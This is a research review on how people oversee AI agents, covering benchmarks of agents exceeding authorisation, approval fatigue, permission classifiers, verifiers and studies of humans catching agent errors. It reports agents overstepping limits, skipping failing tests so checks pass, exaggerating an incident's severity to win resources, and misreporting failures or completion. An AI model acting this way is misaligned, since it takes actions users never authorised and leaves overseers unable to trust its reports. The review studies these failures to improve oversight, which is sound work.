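*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents doing more than their users had authorised into 286 tasks. Each task has a list of actions that would exceed the agent's authority. The software doesn't block those actions, but the agent can finish the task without them. The agent can also consult a simulated user, who refuses any listed action it proposes.

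The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent took at least one of the listed actions. This figure excludes other kinds of overreach, so the true share of runs with overreach could be higher. The researchers built every task around a known failure and added some pressure to repeat it, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep on ordinary tasks.

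There are 14 kinds of pressure. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings, such as a vague limit or an old instruction that seems to apply but no longer does. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings, such as an approved route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority who offers a plausible reason to go further. Only two, a planted command and a forged approval, are malicious.

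| Model | Exceeded authority | At low effort | At high effort | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more, with almost no effect overall. Across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework, the task completion rate was uncorrelated with the rate of overstepping.

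In 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). Developers may have trained models harder against attacks, which would explain the difference, but the study didn't test this. A safeguard that looks only for attackers will miss the violations that occur under benign pressure.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not be the cause, since more cautious agents might both ask more and overstep less. The timing of the questions also gives some reason to doubt that asking prevents overreach. Of the 313 runs in which the agent both consulted the user and overstepped, there were 214 in which it asked only after it had first exceeded its authority. Asking also doesn't protect the user if the question is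 about some other part of the task.

One good run is also weak evidence that an agent will stay within bounds. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. The agent overstepped at least once in 24% of these sets of three runs.

Even people can be unsure what a user has authorised. In one task, the AI agent was supposed to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, but it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this went too far, while the model judge classed the extra details as harmless context. The human and the judge agreed on 97 of 100 runs, but the tasks had unusually explicit lists of forbidden actions, which may have made agreement easier.

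### When permitted steps lead to forbidden ones

An agent may also exceed its authority gradually. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is sufficient, but the agent also looks up the customer's private history and searches a manager's mailbox because the extra detail would improve the draft.

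The benchmark has 648 tasks in which a permitted step returns information that makes a forbidden next step seem natural. For instance, a customer record might mention an earlier complaint without telling the agent to look it up. The agent can exceed its authority by accessing too much data, using a tool it shouldn't, widening the task, or continuing after it should have stopped. The table shows six of the 13 models.

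| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded authority | Completed it within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed more tasks generally overstepped more often. Llama-4-Maverick's low rate is weak evidence of restraint, since an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. But overstepping usually wasn't necessary to succeed, because on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without it in at least one run.

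These rates are much higher than those from AuthorizationBench, probably in part because of how the tasks were selected. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents crossed its boundary in at least two of eight trial runs, and they describe the resulting benchmark as a stress test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the highest rate, was one of the two models used in those trials, so the selection may have raised its rate. A human reviewer also judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of a sample of 20 tasks. Some of the boundaries rest on professional norms that aren't in the instructions, so not every user would object to every violation.

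Approving actions one at a time is a poor defence against this kind of drift, because each request looks like a small extension of the last and the user doesn't see the steps that led to it. Agents tended to access too much data in the first half of a run, and to widen the task or carry on too long later. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how much information the agent can gather early on, and checking later whether it has finished. They also tried a framework that separates planning from execution. It reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of overstepping from 61% to 8%, but the share of tasks the model completed, among those on which it stayed within bounds, fell from 94% to 23%.

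### Habitual approval

The standard objection to frequent requests is that people stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of the requests.

Users who approved 93% of requests may still have been paying attention, since a perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were reasonable. To judge how careful users were, we would need to know how many of the bad requests they refused. Still, a high approval rate does show how a habit of approving without checking could form. Someone who approves 100 requests, one of them harmful, is right 99 times and may never find out about the harmful one.

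Users' own accounts suggest that many approve requests without reading them carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. People are probably less careful than these self-reports suggest.

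About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine, as it would in the drift benchmark.

Experienced users also hand over more decisions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, this rises to more than 40% by around 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. So some people seem to move from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic notes that some may just be changing a default they never liked. The figures also don't measure whether people interrupt at the right moments.

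Having users write rules in advance did not avoid the problem in an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some wrote their own policies. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask", which just postponed the decision, and most of the overreach went ahead because a person had explicitly approved it.

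### Fewer and better requests

The simplest way to reduce approval requests is to make more actions safe. An agent that works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't touch anything important, doesn't need to ask before each edit. But Anthropic points out that sandboxes take work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also can't help with actions whose purpose is to affect the outside world, such as booking a flight.

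The remaining requests should include the information the user needs to decide. To answer "Run update_totals.py?", the user has to know what the script does. A better request is "Change 3,412 stored invoices? A backup from 09:40 can restore them. You asked only for a fix to the function." The user can read this in a few seconds and see that the action goes beyond what they asked for. This approach fits what survey respondents wanted, since 56% wanted finer control over what agents can do and 46% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. But the software, rather than the agent, should count the invoices and confirm the backup, because the agent may be wrong about both.

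A model can also check each action, so that the user hears only about the doubtful ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most of the product's individual and team plans now work this way. A classifier examines each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks a call, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user.

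The figures available here for the classifier's errors are second-hand. A marketing blog's guide, *Claude Code auto mode permission classifier*, says that Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17%. The unofficial Claude Almanac's *Auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate of about 8.5% for the first of the classifier's two stages, a quick filter designed to err towards blocking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 should be blocked. At these rates, about two of the 10 would get through, and the first stage would stop about 84 harmless calls for the second stage to check. A missed call could delete a database, so the most serious actions still need a fixed rule or a person's approval. Anthropic may have improved the classifier since these measurements.

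Such a system is hard to judge by how often it intervenes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the figure would be the same if every blocked action had been harmless.

Kanchi tested a check that compares an agent's actions with its assignment rather than looking for danger. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and both needed the same limited resource. Each had permission to change either incident but authority over only its own. Before each action, the check told a smaller model which agent was acting, what it proposed to do and which agent was responsible for each incident. In 120 runs, the check caught every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident and, by the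 study's main definition, raised no false alarms. It typically took less than a second per action. One agent made the other miss its deadline in 29 of 120 runs without the check, but in only one run with it.

An ordinary user should expect worse results than these, because the checking model had a clear list of who was responsible for which incident and only had to identify the incident an action named. A request to fix an invoice bug comes with no such list, so someone has to decide whether it covers the stored invoices. The check also did not catch harm that an agent could do within its own assignment. In the one run where the other agent still missed its deadline, the first agent had exaggerated the severity of its own incident to claim the shared resource.

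## Checking the finished work

An agent can ask before every risky step and still produce incorrect work. When the invoice agent reports that it has finished, the user can check the result in several ways, each of which covers only part of it.

| Check | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program's behaviour in the cases someone wrote down | Other cases, and whether the code is fit to keep |
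| Inspecting the state left behind | What the files, databases and accounts now contain | Changes in places nobody inspected |
| List of criteria | Each requirement on the list | Requirements missing from the list, and overall quality |
| Model judge | The screenshots, files or messages it receives | Anything they leave out, and misreadings it shares with the agent |
| Second agent | Evidence it finds for itself | Records it can't open or never looks at |
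| Expert review | The whole result, including its quality | Faults that take longer to find than the expert has |

Tests take little effort to repeat, so SWE-Clar could use them to score all the software its agents built. But tests can miss cases, and they can also reject correct work. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change rather than every good solution to the problem.

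If the task was to change something, such as placing an order, the best evidence is the state the agent left behind. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes simulated environments for agents that operate computers, where software compares the database row by row before and after the run. A model then judges whether the differences show the intended change and no others. For an order of two bags of coffee, the comparison should show one new order with the right quantity and address. If it also shows a new monthly subscription, the agent did something extra that it might not report. A customer can't compare a shop's databases, but they can check their order history, basket and account settings.

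A list of criteria breaks "is this right?" into smaller questions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which checks the work of agents that browse the web. It turns the request into a list of criteria, then scores each one against the most relevant screenshots. Better lists accounted for roughly half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people. Early versions added requirements the user had never stated, or deducted points several times for one mistake. A model that saw the agent's work before writing the list tended to write criteria that suited the work, so it is better to write the list from the request alone. The verifier checks separately for side effects, such as an unwanted warranty in the basket, because no list can anticipate them all.

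Rosset and colleagues also score the agent's effort and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product and then can't get past a login page has done nothing wrong, but the user still doesn't have the product.

A model judge is quick, but it can only be as good as the evidence it receives. The judge that was too lenient with agents' self-reports is one example. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that verification has to compare the observed state with the goal, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute.

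A second agent can collect evidence of whether the task was done. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts after the first agent stops. It explores the application, lists what the request requires, and then takes screenshots, reads files or queries databases until it can settle each item. If the task was to save a note, a screenshot shows the text and a file read shows whether the application saved it. The verifier can use the first agent's closing message to decide where to look, but can't accept the message alone as proof that a requirement was met. In one case the task called for a single video, and the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The two other verifiers in the study accepted this, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

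### What a pass is worth

All of these checks make mistakes, so a pass is evidence and not proof. How strong the evidence is depends on three numbers: how often the agent's results are right to begin with, how often the check passes right results, and how often it passes wrong ones. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) / [P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)]

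Suppose 70% of results are right, and the check passes 95% of right results and 30% of wrong ones. The chance that a passing result is right is then 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.09), or 88%. The check may pass many more wrong results if the agent has worked to satisfy it. The table shows what happens to 1,000 results if the check passes 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Wrong results pass 30% of the time | Wrong results pass 80% of the time |
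|---|---|---|
| Right results that pass | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Wrong results that pass | 90 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Chance that a pass is right | 88% | 73% |
| Chance that a failure is right after all | 14% | 37% |

In the second case the check is nearly useless, because a pass raises the chance that the result is right only from 70% to 73%.

A pass is also weaker evidence on harder tasks, where fewer results are right. If only 20% of results are right, a result that passes the original check has a 44% chance of being right, so more than half of the work that passes is wrong. A user who learned to trust the check on easy tasks may not notice this, because the check hasn't changed.

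### Satisfying the check without reaching the goal

The agent in the Reddit collection marked failing tests to be skipped, so the next test run would show no failures even though the program was still broken. The absence of failures is normally a sign of working software, but the agent produced it without fixing the program.

This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose each wrong version of the work has a 30% chance of passing, and the agent can see the result and try again. If four attempts are all wrong and their chances of passing are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.7⁴). Allowing retries can therefore turn the check in the table's first column into something close to the one in the second. Retries also let the agent fix real mistakes, so forbidding them makes little sense. A better precaution is to keep some tests that the agent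 can't see or edit, and run them once at the end. The user can also compare the number of tests that ran before and after the agent's work, which would have exposed the skipped ones.

### How accurate the verifiers are

Rosset and colleagues compared their own verifier and two others, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, with people's judgments of whether a web agent had done what the user asked. WebVoyager's judge looks at the screenshots and the final answer, while WebJudge looks at selected screenshots and the list of actions. The researchers ran both judges with their original models and with GPT-5.2, which their own verifier also uses. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106.

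| Verifier | Wrong results passed (in-house set) | Right results failed (in-house set) | Wrong results passed (outside set) | Right results failed (outside set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

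The newer model mostly made the two older judges stricter. They passed fewer wrong results but failed more right ones, and WebJudge's overall accuracy fell on the in-house set.

The Universal Verifier does much better on wrong results. But its developers used the in-house set while they were improving it, so the 8% of wrong results it passed on the outside set is a better guide than the 1% it passed on the in-house set. If 70% of results are right, then at the outside set's error rates, a result that passes has a 95% chance of being right. However, 44% of the results it rejects would also be right, so a user who discards them all will throw away a lot of good work. All these runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B, and a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

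Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop software (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with a model judge and with a checking program that a model wrote for each task. Each cell gives the share of wrong results the method accepted, then the share of right results it rejected.

| Tasks | Model judge | Generated program | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
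| AndroidWorld | 15% / 30% | 17% / 15% | 8% / 12% |
| OSWorld | 28% / 25% | 26% / 22% | 14% / 29% |
| ScienceBoard | 25% / 40% | 22% / 28% | 5% / 40% |

VeriCUA passed the fewest wrong results on all three sets, and rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims to have finished. On two of the sets, however, it failed more correct results than the generated programs did. This is partly because it declined to give a verdict on 18% to 30% of tasks, and the table counts those as failures. The verifiers and the agents they checked all ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so they may well have shared some misreadings.

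These error rates depend on reference answers that can be wrong. In the outside set, people who labelled the same run agreed with each other only about as well as the Universal Verifier agreed with them. VeriCUA's reference answers came from the benchmarks' own checking programs, which also have faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed a batch of AI benchmarks, verified one, rated three flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

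A model judge may also favour work like its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let the same model do a job and decide whether the result is good enough.

### From passing to acceptable

Even an accurate check may test for too little. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They reviewed 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of these changes.

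That figure already accounts for strict reviewers. METR also showed the maintainers changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusts the agents' acceptance rates upward, counting 34% as 50%.

How much this should worry a user depends on the maintainers' reasons. Sometimes the code didn't fix the problem, or broke something else. Other times it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about. Unlike a human programmer, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share is probably out of date.

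The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting good work. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found acceptable work on only one issue. People had screened this benchmark for overly strict tests, though, so an ordinary project's tests may reject good work more often.

Browser benchmarks have a similar gap. When an agent based on GPT-5 attempted the WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own check passed 91% of the agent's runs and the Universal Verifier passed 71%. On WebTailBench the figures were 63% and 40%. The stricter verifier must have wrongly failed some good work, so these differences don't cleanly measure how much the benchmarks overstate success.

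For many kinds of work, nobody can write adequate tests. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The researchers first tried grading the AI's work against detailed lists of criteria, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of a professional standard. So they had trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's instead and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

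The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the 94% figure is little guide to how often evaluators would agree now that more of the work is good.

Agents have improved quickly on this index. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The best agents now match or beat the professional on about two projects in five, so someone still has to check which projects meet that standard.

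In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standard they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

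Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models reached the standard for an employee on any task. A model can meet 82% of the criteria on average without doing any task acceptably, because a single serious fault can make a piece of work unusable.

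### When the check is almost perfect

Mathematics has the most reliable outcome check available. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Apart from rare bugs in the program, a wrong proof does not pass, however hard the agent worked to get a pass, so P(pass | wrong) in Bayes' rule is practically zero.

Lean can't check whether the theorem it verified is the one somebody had in mind. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way of writing this in Lean leaves out the word "positive". The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

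This mistake would be discovered, because nobody could prove the false version. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever Lean code was included would be wrong about 13% of the time, even if every proof were valid.

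A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the statement with the paper easily, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom Math has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement was right. That makes sense here because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. It wouldn't work for a weak specification like the one that an empty list satisfied, because there the mistake is what makes the specification easy to satisfy.

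### What checking costs

Delegating a task saves time only if checking the result takes less time than doing the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the agent gets it right 70% of the time, and the user redoes it from scratch when the agent fails. With a reliable check that takes 15 minutes, the user spends an average of 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes. If the check takes 45 minutes, the average is 63 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. The break-even checking time is the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand, which is 42 minutes here and would be 12 minutes for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

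The effort of checking a task, relative to doing it, varies widely. Looking up an order takes seconds. Reviewing Astra's pilot experiment meant finding out why a fifth of the runs were empty, which requires some of the same thought as designing the experiment. Machine checking can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena author's own computer ran out of memory checking it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

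Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from its test and now partly automates it. Most charts are also quick to check, which probably matters as much as the success rate.

A verifier that can decline to answer lets the user concentrate on the doubtful cases. On the phone tasks, VeriCUA gave a verdict on 82% of runs and was right about 95% of those. A user who can tolerate about one wrong verdict in twenty could check only the other 18% by hand. On the desktop tasks, the user would have to check 22%, and about one in nine of the remaining verdicts would be wrong.

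If the agent has done the same thing many times, the user can check a random sample. Suppose it has corrected 3,412 invoices and 5% of them are wrong. The chance that 60 picked at random are all correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. The user or a program has to pick the sample after the work is finished, because an agent that knows which invoices will be checked could get only those right.

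Sampling is enough when the user cares about the overall error rate and can repair any errors the sample misses. It is a poor way to find a single disastrous mistake. If exactly one of the 3,412 invoices is wrong, a sample of 60 has less than a 2% chance of including it. The sample can also miss rare kinds of invoice, such as refunds or foreign currencies, so the user should pick a few of each to check. The totals don't need sampling, because a program can compare every new total with the old one. The original fault changed totals by a cent at most, so the program can list any that differ by more than that, such as one that went from 1999 to 19.99.

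## How well people catch an agent's errors

A program can pick out invoices with suspicious totals, but someone still has to recognise what is wrong with them. In two 2026 studies that measured how often people find an agent's mistakes, people missed many of them.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, the system that lets users edit the agent's plan, to supervise three tasks at once. They could step in at any time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

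| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Example of what people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List a recipe site's tuna appetisers | 5 of 10 | The agent never scrolled down to the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the child's ticket price |

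In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

The right answer wasn't always clear, because people changed their minds during the task. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest price or the weekend price. Some people added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. One person saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was "probably good enough". A display that compares the result with the original request can therefore report a failure when the user finds the result acceptable, or report success when the user now wants something else.

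### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, people judged finished answers using three trial displays that the researchers had made by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests.

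| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

Each display came with its own tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process".

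An agent can follow a sensible method and still get a detail wrong. If it opens the aquarium's website, finds the prices and multiplies them by four visits, it has done what most people would do, but one of the prices may be a guess. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found that price or guessed it. Looking at the process is more useful for rejecting answers than for accepting them. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required.

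People also trusted answers because they came with evidence, which they didn't always look at. Some didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, and several thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

### Faster, but no more accurate

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the agent's full trace in one display. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

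The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new display. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which gives a g of −0.65 after the correction.

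| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide. The first two include zero, so the new display may have made no difference to speed or accuracy, and the third only just excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence are probably still too narrow, because some of the judgments came from the same person. The researchers also compared several subgroups, so one was more likely to show a large effect by chance.

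The small gain in accuracy means that people judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, compared with 35 with the ordinary one. The paper's averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The gain came entirely from people accepting two right answers that they rejected with the ordinary display.

The green ticks may have contributed to people's misplaced confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser, which fewer people would do in everyday use, and this probably made the difference in results between the two displays smaller than it would otherwise be.

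### Checking code that seems to work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

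People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes.

The billing program shows that a user can actively check an agent's work without examining what matters. The program's job was to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code wouldn't necessarily expose the defect. A test with a cancelled charge is more thoughtful but would also pass. To find the defect, the user has to test a refund, such as a $50 refund on a $50 charge, and notice that the total is $50 instead of zero.

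The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop is from 65 to 40, so most people did check, but many weren't checking for anything specific. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them and didn't recognise it.

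Visible activity is also a poor sign of careful work. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. A tool that rated reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could easily rank careful reviewers as idle.

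Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so knowing the subject seems to help more than being familiar with the tool.

Even experts miss many of an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos that contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 40% of the errors where the AI had missed something, compared with 51% where it had reported something that wasn't there.

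### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Because skill helps people catch errors, it would be worrying if working with agents eroded it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent takes over the work, its user gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. This makes the user less able to spot a problem or step in, particularly in the rare and difficult cases where doing so matters most.

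The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that the people who monitored automated systems had often done the job by hand, and reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). In 1995, Endsley and Kiris described a related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who supervise a system instead of taking part become less aware of its state.

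People can miss an agent's errors because of complacency or deskilling. Complacency is a lapse of attention that sets in when a system is usually right, and a person can recover from it in a moment. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) defines deskilling as the loss of an existing skill or the failure to develop one, and paying closer attention won't supply the missing skill.

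As evidence of deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that linked AI use to a decline in the skills of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Neither study is about overseeing an agent. The first was observational, so it can't rule out other causes, and the second doesn't show that anyone became worse at catching errors.

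Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers provide more direct evidence. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size because an agent had written the code. Another pointed out that developers have to review the code again each time the agent fixes something. But these problems come from working with unfamiliar code, and would also arise for a developer whose skills were intact.

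Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents will learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

The coding experiment gives some support to each side. Beginners caught far fewer defects, so a loss of skill would probably matter. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who didn't, although they might have started out more skilled. Before the second round, everyone saw how their first three programs had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. So overseeing an agent can improve a person's oversight, at least over an hour or so and with feedback on what they missed. Most users never get that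 feedback, and the experiment didn't measure effects over several years.

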